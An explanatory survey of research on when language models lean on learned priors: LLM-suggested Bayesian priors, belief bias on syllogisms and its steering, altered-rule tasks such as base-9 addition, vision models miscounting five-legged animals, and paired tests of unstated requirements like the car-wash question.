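In some tasks, the pretrained prior is the reason to use a language model. A statistician who wants to know how age and blood pressure affect the risk of heart disease may have data on only a few dozen patients. In a Bayesian analysis, each effect gets a prior distribution, typically a bell curve centred on a best guess, with a width that expresses uncertainty. Setting these priors from the medical literature takes a lot of work, and a language model has already been trained on much of that literature.

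Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for informative priors in two analyses, one of heart disease and one of the strength of concrete. The models got the direction of every effect right, for example that men have a higher risk of heart disease and that adding water weakens concrete. Their confidence was less reliable. Each model proposed a narrower and a wider set of priors for heart disease and expressed more confidence in the narrower set, but for Claude and Gemini the wider set agreed better with the data. ChatGPT's wider set was so vague that it left out information the model evidently had.

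Disagreement with one dataset does not prove a prior wrong. All three models' priors gave age a much larger effect than it had in the heart data, and Riegler and colleagues call the weak effect surprising, since risk is known to rise with age. The data came from patients whom doctors were already examining for heart disease. The priors may have been fairly accurate for the general population and wrong only for this selected group.

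The width matters because it determines how quickly the data can correct a bad guess. Zou and Liu derive a simple rule for a single effect, when the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale. Let δ be the error in the model's guess, τ the width of the prior and σ² the variance of the noise in the data. If δ² is at most 2τ², using the prior is never worse on average than ignoring it. Otherwise it helps only up to a sample size of

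n = σ² / (δ² − 2τ²)

Suppose the guess is off by 0.5 and the noise variance is 1. With a width of 0.2, the prior helps for at most five observations and does harm after that. With a width of 0.4, the same wrong guess never does harm on average. Models' stated widths are a poor basis for this calculation. Zou and Liu cite a test of eleven models whose 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning may not fix this. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that larger models estimated population statistics more accurately, but that extra reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy or calibration.

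When Zou and Liu replaced the feature names with labels such as "feature_1", Claude Opus 4.7 returned a centre of zero and a width of one every time, a standard way of expressing no opinion. Offering no guess was right, because the names are the evidence the model is supposed to use in this task. In a logic puzzle, by contrast, an answer that depended on the variables' names would be suspicious.

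With the names, the benefit was modest. Zou and Liu compared the models' priors with the best conventional ones, which start from zero and adapt to the data. On New York housing data from 2026, which the model could not have memorised, its prior reduced the prediction error by 5.8%. The gains on two other datasets were marginal, and on a fourth the average error rose. Across 18 further problems, the models' guesses helped on six and hurt on four. The safer methods kept the model's guess but used the data to determine how much weight to give it. Setting the prior's width from the data, instead of fixing it at one, cut the harm of a wrong guess by three quarters.

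## Tasks that tell the model to set its knowledge aside

A statistician who asks a model for a prior wants it to use what it has learned about house prices or heart disease. Other tasks require the model to set aside what it has learned, such as judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, regardless of whether any of these statements is true, or adding numbers in base 9 instead of base 10. The case for calling the use of a prior a shortcut is strongest in these tasks, because the instructions specify part of the intended mechanism, so nobody has to infer that part from the results.

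### Validity and plausibility

A *syllogism* is an argument with two premises and a conclusion that together relate three categories. It is *valid* if the conclusion has to be true whenever both premises are true. Researchers call it *plausible* if the conclusion is true in the real world. All four combinations are possible:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are retrievers. All retrievers are dogs. So all labradors are dogs. | All labradors are retrievers. All retrievers are cats. So all labradors are cats. |
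| Invalid | All labradors are mammals. All dogs are mammals. So all labradors are dogs. | All labradors are mammals. All cats are mammals. So all labradors are cats. |

The arguments in each row have the same form and differ only in the words "dogs" and "cats". Swapping these words is an invariance test, since it changes the truth of the conclusion but not the validity of the argument. The arguments in each column share a conclusion but have different premises, so switching between them is a sensitivity test. A model that used only the conclusion would accept both arguments on the left, reject both on the right, and be correct half the time.

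A *content effect* is the influence of plausibility on a judgement that should depend only on logical form. Psychologists also call it belief bias when it occurs in people.

### Belief bias in people and early models

Evans, Barston and Pollard showed in 1983 that people often judge a syllogism valid because its conclusion is plausible, even when the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. People also tend to reject inferences whose conclusions they disbelieve, as *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025), the most influential explanation of this belief bias is that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slower, analytical one, and that the bias appears when intuition supplies the answer.

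In 2022, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, report that the models in the 2022 study were significantly more accurate on syllogisms with plausible conclusions. A model might, for example, accept the invalid argument that some students are professors because all students read and some readers are professors. The 2022 study found a similar bias in the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check an if-then rule. People find this much easier when the rule is a familiar one, such as a minimum drinking age. The resemblance to people doesn't show that the cause is the same, and for some years nobody had a good explanation of what happened inside the models.

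### Measuring the effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues built a set of 1,280 syllogisms. They combined all 64 possible pairs of premise forms with ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and made a plausible and an implausible version of each. They then asked ten open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, whether each conclusion logically followed. To measure the bias, they used the formula

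CE = ½ × [A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)]

where CE is the content effect and A is the model's accuracy on one kind of syllogism. The result is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 1 if it completely determines the answer. These are the results for their two main models when they had to answer immediately:

| Syllogisms | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
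|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100% | 97.3% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 90.8% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.213 |

For Qwen2.5-32B, plausibility made a difference of 39 percentage points on valid arguments and 31 on invalid ones, an average of about 35 points, or 0.35. Qwen3-14B seldom accepted an invalid argument because its conclusion was plausible, and most of its bias came from rejecting valid arguments with absurd conclusions.

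When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B. Across all ten models, the effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for immediate answers and from −0.006 to 0.147 with reasoning. Qwen3-32B was an exception because its effect was small (about 0.06) with or without reasoning. The test had only 384 items, so a value like 0.014 is hard to distinguish from zero.

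Reasoning doesn't always help. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) gave Llama 4 Maverick a few solved examples before each syllogism. When they added written reasoning to the examples, the content effect rose from 3.8 to 10.1 points out of a possible 100. The comparison used only 200 syllogisms, so part of the rise could be chance.

### Validity and plausibility inside the model

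Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias in the models' *activations*, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer. They averaged the activations just before the model answered "valid" and subtracted the average just before it answered "invalid", which gave a direction in the space of activations. They computed a second direction the same way from a task in which the model judged single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", true or false.

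The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The validity direction's similarity to directions for two other yes-or-no judgements, including whether a request was harmful, was between −0.17 and 0.13, so the overlap does not arise merely because both tasks have two possible answers.

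They then *steered* the models by adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, as the models ran. In late layers, the validity direction could reverse nearly all of a model's validity judgements. The direction for true and false could have much the same effect, although it came from a task without any arguments. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where the direction from one task reversed more than three quarters of the judgements in the other.

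Models whose validity and plausibility directions were more similar tended to have larger content effects. But step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity, so similarity alone doesn't produce the effect. Perhaps reasoning makes the model's judgment of validity clear enough that a small influence from plausibility no longer changes its answer.

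Finally, they tried to remove the bias by steering the models away from the activations typical of the true-or-false task. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model still made almost as many mistakes, but they were spread more evenly over the four kinds of syllogism. For Qwen3-14B, the paper reports that the content effect fell to 0.043 and accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The 96.7% may be a misprint, because the paper gives the same figure for step-by-step reasoning.

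Valentino and colleagues had more success with a method that adjusts the steering for each argument by comparing the model's activations with stored activations from arguments whose validity is known. In Llama 3.2 3B, this raised accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6% and cut the content effect from 17.5 to 4.0 points. Since the method depends on recognising valid arguments from the activations, the improvement suggests that the activations contained information about validity that the model's answers didn't fully reflect.

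Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025), as summarised by Akinfaderin and Diallo, traced the *circuit* for syllogisms, meaning the set of network components that produce the answer. In the first argument in the table above, "retrievers" is the middle term, which links the premises but does not appear in the conclusion. The circuit suppresses this term and carries forward the information needed for the conclusion. Other components, which encode beliefs about the world, interfere with the circuit. These findings also suggest that models learn a procedure for logical form, but that its output gets mixed with world knowledge.

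### A competition that penalises content effects

SemEval, an annual series of competitions for language-processing systems, made this mixing the subject of a task in 2026. Entrants to Task 11 had to judge syllogisms in roundabout everyday wording, in some parts of the competition with irrelevant premises added or in 12 languages. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, give the scoring rule for judging validity as

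score = accuracy / [1 + ln(1 + content effect)]

with both quantities on a scale of 0 to 100. A system with 95% accuracy scores 95 if it has no content effect and about 40 if its content effect is 3 points. The rule therefore writes part of the intended mechanism into the score, because two equally accurate systems get different scores if the errors of one depend more on plausibility.

The rule also penalises something else. SemEval's content effect is the average of two differences in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and the other between valid and invalid ones. A system that simply says "invalid" too often will have a large difference of the latter kind, even if it ignores content completely. Akinfaderin and Diallo built something close to this. They had language models translate each syllogism into logical notation and a program called Z3 decide whether it was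 valid. Translation errors made many valid arguments look invalid:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 50.5% | 53.9% |
| Invalid | 98.0% | 97.2% |

Plausibility hardly affected the accuracy, and Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula gives a content effect of −0.02. By SemEval's definition, it was 26.3 points.

The score is also very sensitive to chance. The English test on validity had 191 syllogisms, or about 48 of each kind. A system that gets one of them wrong has a content effect of about 1 point, and its score falls from 100 to 58. Kartáč and colleagues calculate that an unbiased system with 98% accuracy should expect a content effect of about 2.3 points from luck alone. When they compared the entries with simulated unbiased systems, only four had a significantly larger content effect than chance would produce. (With so few items, some of the others may still have had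 a real bias that the test couldn't detect.)

Some systems did well by judging validity outside the language model. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) scored a perfect 100 on this test with a system that extracts the form of each syllogism and looks it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. Kartáč and colleagues had a small model translate the sentences into logic one at a time, and a theorem prover judged the result. On their validation data, this system had 95.8% accuracy and a content effect of 2.3 points, compared with 84.2% and 14.7 points when the same model judged the syllogisms directly. The model did even worse when it judged the translated formulas itself, with 79.2% and 20.2 points, possibly because the formulas still contained words such as "computer". Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, let the model judge validity but trained it on syllogisms with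 abstract placeholders instead of real things, and reached 96.3% accuracy.

A lookup table works well for someone who only wants correct verdicts on syllogisms. But the organisers wanted to find out how language models can acquire reasoning that doesn't depend on content, and they can't learn much about that from a system that avoids using the model's reasoning.

Even in logic, someone has to specify the intended answers. The labels in the data Kartáč and colleagues used followed Aristotle's logic, which assumes that every category has members. Without this assumption, "all labradors are dogs" and "all labradors are canines" don't imply that some dogs are canines, because there might be no labradors. Kartáč and colleagues examined their system's 31 errors on the validation and test data and considered only six to be clear mistakes. Most of the others came from wrong labels or from differences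 between Aristotle's logic and modern logic.

### Is belief bias reasonable?

There is a serious case for belief bias. A valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion, so a false conclusion is evidence of a flaw somewhere. Suppose half the arguments a person meets are valid, and the conclusion is true in 90% of the valid ones and 50% of the invalid ones. By Bayes' rule, an argument with a true conclusion has a 64% chance of being valid, and one with a false conclusion has 17%. A reader who finds the form hard to check would benefit from considering whether the conclusion is true.

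A language model may also have learned that valid arguments usually have true conclusions. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that most valid arguments in the training text have true premises, so models rarely see a valid argument for a false conclusion. Nobody has tested this, but if it is right, the prior that links plausibility with validity is accurate for ordinary text.

In these tests, plausibility is no guide to validity, because plausible arguments are no more likely to be valid than implausible ones. The premises are also given. A false premise such as "All retrievers are cats" already explains why the conclusion is false, so the false conclusion is no reason to doubt the argument's form. As with the cipher, the input is enough to determine the answer.

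World knowledge can even prove that an argument is invalid. The argument about cats has two true premises and a false conclusion, which a valid argument can't have. A model that rejected it for this reason would be reasoning soundly, but from facts about labradors and cats that the task told it to ignore. A test that checks only the answers can't distinguish this reasoning from rejecting the argument because its conclusion sounds silly.

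The other part of the defence is that people outside the laboratory mostly care about truth. If someone asks whether the argument that all labradors are cats is a good one, "no" is a sensible reply, because an argument with an absurd premise gives nobody a reason to believe its conclusion. Whether that reply is an error depends on the instruction. In their main prompt, Bertolazzi and colleagues told models to say "valid" if the conclusion logically follows from the premises, which leaves little room for a question about truth. One of their alternative prompts was less clear because it asked about "logical soundness", and in logic a sound argument must have true premises as well as a valid form. Under that wording, a model could be correct to reject a valid argument with a false premise. This ambiguity doesn't explain the main result, though, since Qwen2.5-32B's content effect was 0.348 with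 the main prompt and averaged 0.341 over all three wordings.

Removing the content effect permanently would be a mistake, because the right behaviour depends on the request. Valentino and colleagues tested their steered models on Rulebreakers, where formal logic can lead to conclusions that the facts rule out. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 85.6% in Gemma 2 9B and from 40.2% to 38.6% in Llama 3.2 1B, and stayed the same in Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma also got worse at a purely logical test, so steering may have damaged its general reasoning. Still, a model that always sets its knowledge aside would be a poor assistant for someone who wants to know whether to believe an argument.

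### Base 9 and other altered rules

An instruction can also replace a familiar rule with a new one. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that models of the time handled well and changed a convention in each, while keeping the general procedure the same. One task was addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine, so 35 + 46 is 82 instead of 81. Another used a fictional version of Python that numbers lists from one instead of zero, and a chess task swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops.

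A model could fail such a task because it hasn't understood the new rule. To test for this, Wu and colleagues added *comprehension checks*, much simpler questions whose answers also depend on the rule. For base 9, they asked for the whole number after a given one (18 is followed by 20). GPT-4 usually passed the checks. It still did consistently worse on the tasks under the new rules, though mostly better than chance. In arithmetic, some scores dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in most of the unusual bases but did not close it.

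Later models had extra training by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards correct final answers. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen2.5 models this way on mathematics problems, then tested them on problems in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had replaced a real mathematical rule with an invented one. Accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on altered ones for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model. In one altered problem, addition and subtraction came before multiplication and division, which would make 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20 instead of 14. The model ignored this rule and used the normal order.

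Faulty problems probably explain little of the fall, since three reviewers judged about 95% of a sample solvable. An answer counted as correct only if it applied the invented rule, and the larger model managed this on two problems in five. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call it definitive evidence that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning. They also don't report how the models did on the altered problems before reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show whether that training made the models more or less flexible.

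### Recitation or lack of practice

A drop in performance under altered rules has at least two possible explanations. The model may be falling back on the usual rule, or it may be following the new one but making more mistakes because it has had less practice. People are also slower and less accurate in base 9, but this doesn't mean they can't add. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse under time pressure, but expect them to succeed given enough time to think and revise.

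Some of Wu and colleagues' results suggest that practice with the altered rules helps. Models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in the rarely used bases 9 and 11. Among altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best on one that guitarists often use. Performance under the usual and altered rules also tended to rise and fall together, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

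An altered rule can also make a task harder in its own right. A musician who has to name a note of a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the familiar key and then convert it, which adds a step. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) similarly argues that models may fail letter puzzles with a rearranged alphabet because they are bad at counting positions, rather than because they can't reason by analogy.

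*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to separate the explanations. The researchers gave models short computer programs and formal rules for what each symbol does, then asked for the final values of the variables. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction. In another, they replaced the symbols with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, which hardly ever appears in text. Both versions are unfamiliar, but only the swapped symbols have a usual meaning that conflicts with the rules.

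| Model | Usual symbols | New symbols | Swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 77% | 48% | 2% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |

For every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, the version with swapped symbols was much harder than the other altered version. Lack of practice alone should have made the two about equally hard, so the gap is good evidence that the symbols' usual meanings interfered. Most of the models could also match the formal rules to plain descriptions almost perfectly, so they seem to have understood the notation. But the prior isn't the only influence. When Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the same kind of rules in a different formal notation, QwQ's score with swapped symbols rose from 7% to 71%, although the usual meaning of "+" was the same in both.

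Step-by-step reasoning helped less here than it did with syllogisms. Without it, Llama 3.3 70B scored 25% with the usual symbols and 5% with swapped ones. Reasoning tripled its score with the usual symbols but left it close to zero with swapped ones, probably because a model can write out its steps and still read "+" as addition in every one.

The pattern changes with very long programs. Thimmaiah and colleagues automatically generated programs with a median length of 794 lines. On these, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with the usual symbols, 47% with new ones and 39% with swapped ones, while GPT-5-mini scored 55%, 23% and 17%. New symbols alone caused most of the drop, so it probably came mainly from unfamiliarity and the length of the task, and less from conflict with the usual meanings.

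These models date from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are much stronger. Gemini 2.5 Pro already made almost no such errors on short programs, so newer models probably handle those well, but long programs are a harder test.

When a model gets a base-9 sum wrong, it has taken a shortcut only if it fell back on the usual base-10 rule. A model that slips while carrying in base 9 is still using the intended mechanism, even though its answer is just as useless to the user. Testers can often distinguish the two kinds of error by recording the wrong answers as well as counting them. If a model answers 81 for 35 + 46 in base 9, it has probably added in base 10, whereas 83 looks more like a slip.

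## Cases that break the usual pattern

A prompt that asks a model to add in base 9 makes clear that the usual base-10 rules don't apply. But if a model is asked how many legs a dog has in a picture of a five-legged dog, it has to detect from the picture that the usual answer is wrong. The intended mechanism is also less clear than in base 9, because expecting four legs is correct for almost every dog.

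### Counting legs that should not be there

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested *vision language models*, which take images as well as text, on altered pictures of well-known animals. They had an image generator draw each animal from the side and then add one leg. After discarding unclear pictures, they had 91 animals: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. The questions were neutral ("How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal"), and the model had to reply with a number. Six other parts of the test used logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and grids of shapes.

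As a control, Vo and colleagues asked five leading models of the time about 66 unaltered pictures, and all five answered every question correctly. On the altered pictures of animals, the same models were right 2% of the time, and 94% of their answers gave the usual number of legs. Their average accuracy across all seven parts of the test was 17%.

Some of these failures don't come from a pretrained prior. Vo and colleagues invented their grids of shapes, so no model could have learned them in training. In each grid, one cell broke the pattern. The models counted the shapes in that cell correctly only 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers were the count that would have fit the pattern.

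A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs may have miscounted rather than given the usual number by default. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses 554 *minimal pairs* to separate these two errors. Each is a pair of test items with one small difference that changes the correct answer. For example, the same car has four wheels in one picture and six in the other. Most of the numbers are small, because models count small numbers fairly well. The model chose from four numbers, including the usual one and the one in the altered picture. The table gives the average accuracy of 16 models on this test and of the five models on the animal test, along with people's results.

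| Test | Pictures | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | Unaltered | 100% | 100% |
| Animal legs | Altered | 2.1% | 93.8% |
| CounterCount | Unaltered | 91.6% | 98.9% |
| CounterCount | Altered | 49.5% | 97.5% |

In CounterCount, the models gave the usual number for 39% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11%. The usual number made up 77% of their errors, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Some of these errors could be miscounts by one, but such miscounts should be off in the other direction about as often.

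*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) uses the same kind of pairs for five subjects, including fashion and medical images. It uses the unaltered picture to check that the model can answer the question at all.

Newer models do better, though it is hard to say by how much. When Vo and colleagues added GPT-5, it averaged 31% over the seven parts of their test, with 85% on the questions about chess pieces but only 5% on those about animals. AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that compiles published scores, listed ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro first on this test in October 2026, with 83.6%. The test's pictures have been public since 2025, so some of the improvement may come from training on them or on similar ones.

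CounterCount is more recent and includes models from 2026. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the unaltered pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B did best on the altered pictures, at 64.6%. Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off for these tests. When they turned it on in four open-weight models, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by an average of only 3.8 percentage points.

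### When "four" is the better answer

There is a good case for answering "four", because extra legs are much rarer than mistakes in seeing them. Suppose that one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and that a model's perception gives a count of five for 90% of those pictures and for 0.1% of normal ones. In a million pictures, it would count five legs in 90 of the 100 that show five, and in about 1,000 of the 999,900 normal ones. A count of five is therefore right in 90 cases out of about 1,090, or 8%.

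A model that always answers "four" would make 100 mistakes in these million pictures, while a model that always trusted its perception would make about 1,010. For ordinary photographs, then, "four" is the reasonable answer even when perception reports five. The result changes quickly if altered pictures are more common:

| Share of dog pictures with five legs | Chance that a report of five legs is right |
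|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| All | 100% |

Always answering "four" can be the best policy for ordinary photographs and still score zero on a test made entirely of altered pictures, where "four" is always wrong. An accuracy of 2% on altered animals means that the model's answers hardly depend on the picture when it conflicts with the prior, not that the model misleads its users 98% of the time. A model that always rejected the usual number would avoid the error of giving it by default on every altered picture, much as it would in the everyday part of TRAPQA, so a test also needs unaltered pictures. A high score on the unaltered pictures is weak evidence by itself, because a model could answer most of those questions with the image removed.

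The defence also helps to explain an asymmetry in CounterCount. The models gave the usual number about 65% of the time when the edit had removed something, such as a leg, but only 22% to 36% of the time when it had added something. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook. Another possible reason is that ordinary photographs often hide a leg, so three visible legs are weak evidence that a cat has only three, whereas no ordinary camera angle makes a cat appear to have five. The usual wording, "How many legs does this cat have?", adds to the ambiguity because it is about the cat, and a hidden leg still counts.

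However, a user's question can be evidence that a case is unusual. People rarely ask how many legs a normal dog has. If they are 100 times as likely to ask about a dog with five legs as about a normal one, the chance that a report of five is right rises from 8% to 90%. Some mistakes also matter more than others. A vet looking for an extra toe or a customs officer checking for fake logos asks because there might be an exception, so the default answer is useless to them. Often the most helpful reply would be that the dog appears to have five legs, which is unusual enough to be worth checking. Neither test allows that reply, because the model has to give a single number.

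The best remedy for weak perception is to examine the image more carefully. If a second look made errors independent of the first, two consecutive reports of five legs would be right 99% of the time, even if only one picture in 10,000 were altered. Two looks by the same model probably share many errors, so a different method should help more. In the test by Vo and colleagues, Moondream, a small model that counts by marking each object's position, was correct on about 74% of the altered animals. Molmo 72B, which can point to objects but doesn't always do so, was right 90% of the time when it pointed.

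### What a warning should change

If the defence is right, a warning should make a large difference. With the perception assumed above, a report of five legs would be right 90% of the time even if the model took the warning to mean that only one picture in 100 was altered. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw, but accuracy on the altered pictures rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%. Vo and colleagues got a smaller improvement, 1.9 points, by telling models to ignore prior knowledge and rely on the image.

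So the rarity of five-legged dogs can't be the whole explanation. Either the models kept favouring the usual number after they had reason to stop, or their perception was much worse than assumed in the calculation. There is evidence for both. In the strongest version of their test, Vo and colleagues showed the model a normal animal and an altered one, each with the correct count, and then said that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, but it still gave the usual number 30% of the time, although the hint had ruled that number out. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the usual number only 13% of the time, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%, so it had mostly abandoned the default but still usually miscounted the legs. When a model's perception is this poor, "four" is a sensible guess about an ordinary dog, and the perception is the main fault.

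Vo and colleagues also tested the component that processes images in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. A simple classifier trained on that component's output told four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy, but the complete model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged ones. The output therefore contained information that the model's answers didn't reflect, although the classifier may have relied partly on traces of the image editing. The complete model was also only 66% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five. Knowledge of familiar animals can't explain those errors, so some of the model's trouble was with counting itself.

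The quality of the evidence affects people too. Vo and colleagues showed 78 volunteers the animals for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. With 0.2 seconds, the volunteers gave the correct number for about half of the altered animals and the usual number for 34%. With 2 seconds, they gave the correct number for 94% and the usual number for 5%. A prior should have less influence as the evidence improves, as it did here.

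The comparison with people is slightly unfair to the models. The volunteers in CounterCount first had to pass a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew to expect altered pictures. The human results also combine the answers of 25 people by majority vote. But warning the models helped so little that the volunteers' experience probably explains only a small part of the gap.

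### The car wash question in pairs

The fifth leg is visible in the picture of a five-legged dog, but in the car wash question the model has to supply the unstated fact that overrides its default, which is that the car has to be there. Li and colleagues compared answers about a car wash and a coffee shop at different distances. They argue that the usual way of scoring such questions is misleading, because if every question requires the car, a model that always answers "drive" gets full marks.

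They therefore write each question in two versions. In the *active* version, an unstated requirement applies, such as having the car at the car wash. In the *removed* version, a small change lifts the requirement, for example because the person only wants to buy a gift card. Let p_A be the probability that the model chooses the more demanding action, here driving, in the active version, and let p_R be the probability that it does so in the removed version. The model's *selectivity* is

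S = p_A − p_R

A model that drives when it needs the car and walks when it doesn't has S = 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always drives has S = 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always walks has S = 0 − 0 = 0. Ordinary accuracy on the active questions is p_A, so a model that always drives gets a perfect score on that measure.

Accuracy over both versions is ½(p_A + 1 − p_R), and ordinary accuracy exceeds it by

p_A − ½(p_A + 1 − p_R) = ½[p_R − (1 − p_A)]

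Here p_R is how often the model applies a requirement that isn't there, and 1 − p_A is how often it misses a requirement that is there. Testing only the active version therefore makes a model look better than it is whenever it applies absent requirements more often than it misses real ones.

### How much the missing car weighs

In the distance experiment, the preference for walking fell similarly for both destinations but was lower for the car wash. Li and colleagues measured this preference at 14 distances as the log odds of "walk" against "drive", and the two curves correlated at between 0.80 and 0.97 in all seven models.

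Bayes' rule also adds log odds, so the gap between the curves can be read as the weight a model gives to the need for the car. For Qwen3-32B, the gap averaged 2.9, equivalent to evidence of about 18 to 1 in favour of driving. But the model favoured walking 10 metres to a coffee shop by more than 4,000 to 1, so it still strongly favoured walking to the car wash. The need for the car should have been decisive, just as a test result that never occurs with the common illness rules that illness out.

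GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the only one of the seven to choose driving at every distance. The need for the car had slightly less weight in this model, at about 12 to 1. It answered correctly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, at about 2.5 to 1 for a coffee shop 10 metres away. Someone who tested it only on the car wash question would have concluded that it understood the requirement.

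Li and colleagues found the same pattern in questions about someone who wants to fill up at a petrol station or replace a flat tyre. In two other experiments, they varied the price at a cheaper shop that didn't offer the required service, and the distance over which someone had to carry a heavy purchase. In both, the requirement influenced most of the models' answers enough to make them correct at every price or distance. The models answered immediately, without written reasoning, so these scores may understate what they can do when they work through the question.

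### A hundred pairs that people agreed on

Li and colleagues tested 14 models on the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 everyday prompts they wrote to measure how common the problem is. Average accuracy was 84% on the 142 basic prompts with an active requirement. It was only 62% when something had to be physically present, as at the car wash, and between 82% and 93% for other requirements, such as a shop being open or a tool being able to do the job. In 19 scenarios with three versions of the same misleading cue, accuracy rose from 70% with a strong cue to 84% with a weak one.

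HOB also has removed versions, but their wording differs a good deal from that of the active ones, with an average difference in length of ten words. A change in the answer could therefore come from some other part of the rewording, so Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 much closer pairs whose two versions differ in length by an average of a quarter of a word. In one pair, the only change is from a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp.

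CORE-100 relies on human judgement to establish the intended mechanism. Li and colleagues asked trained volunteers to rate 141 candidate scenarios. Five people judged each version of a scenario, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the better action in each version and the edit reversed their choice. Two other people compared the versions side by side to check that only the intended fact had changed. Li and colleagues fixed the final pairs before showing them to any model.

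CORE-100 tests whether a model uses the requirements that ordinary people recognise, which is a reasonable choice but excludes cases where a model knows more than they do. One discarded scenario depended on the rules for passport appointments at a post office, but the raters chose to walk there whichever version they read, because the rules are not widely known. A model that knew the rules could have given better advice. Another discarded scenario assumed that a jewellery shop wouldn't replace a watch battery, although many do. The wording of the scenarios is also a little artificial. Li and colleagues had planned to require an average naturalness rating of 4 out of 5, but lowered this to 3 because the original limit would have excluded every scenario that met the other conditions.

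They gave ten models each question seven times, with a choice of two actions. These are the results for six of the models and for the raters:

| | Demanding action when required (p_A) | Demanding action when not required (p_R) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
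| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, so an ordinary test would have ranked it first. But 18% of the time it applied requirements that weren't there, which put it fourth in selectivity. All ten models made this mistake more often than they missed requirements, so testing only the active versions would have overstated how well they all did. Nine of the ten were less selective than the raters, but the raters had an advantage because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions. At least four of the five raters agreed on every version, so the raters' selectivity couldn't have been lower than 0.6.

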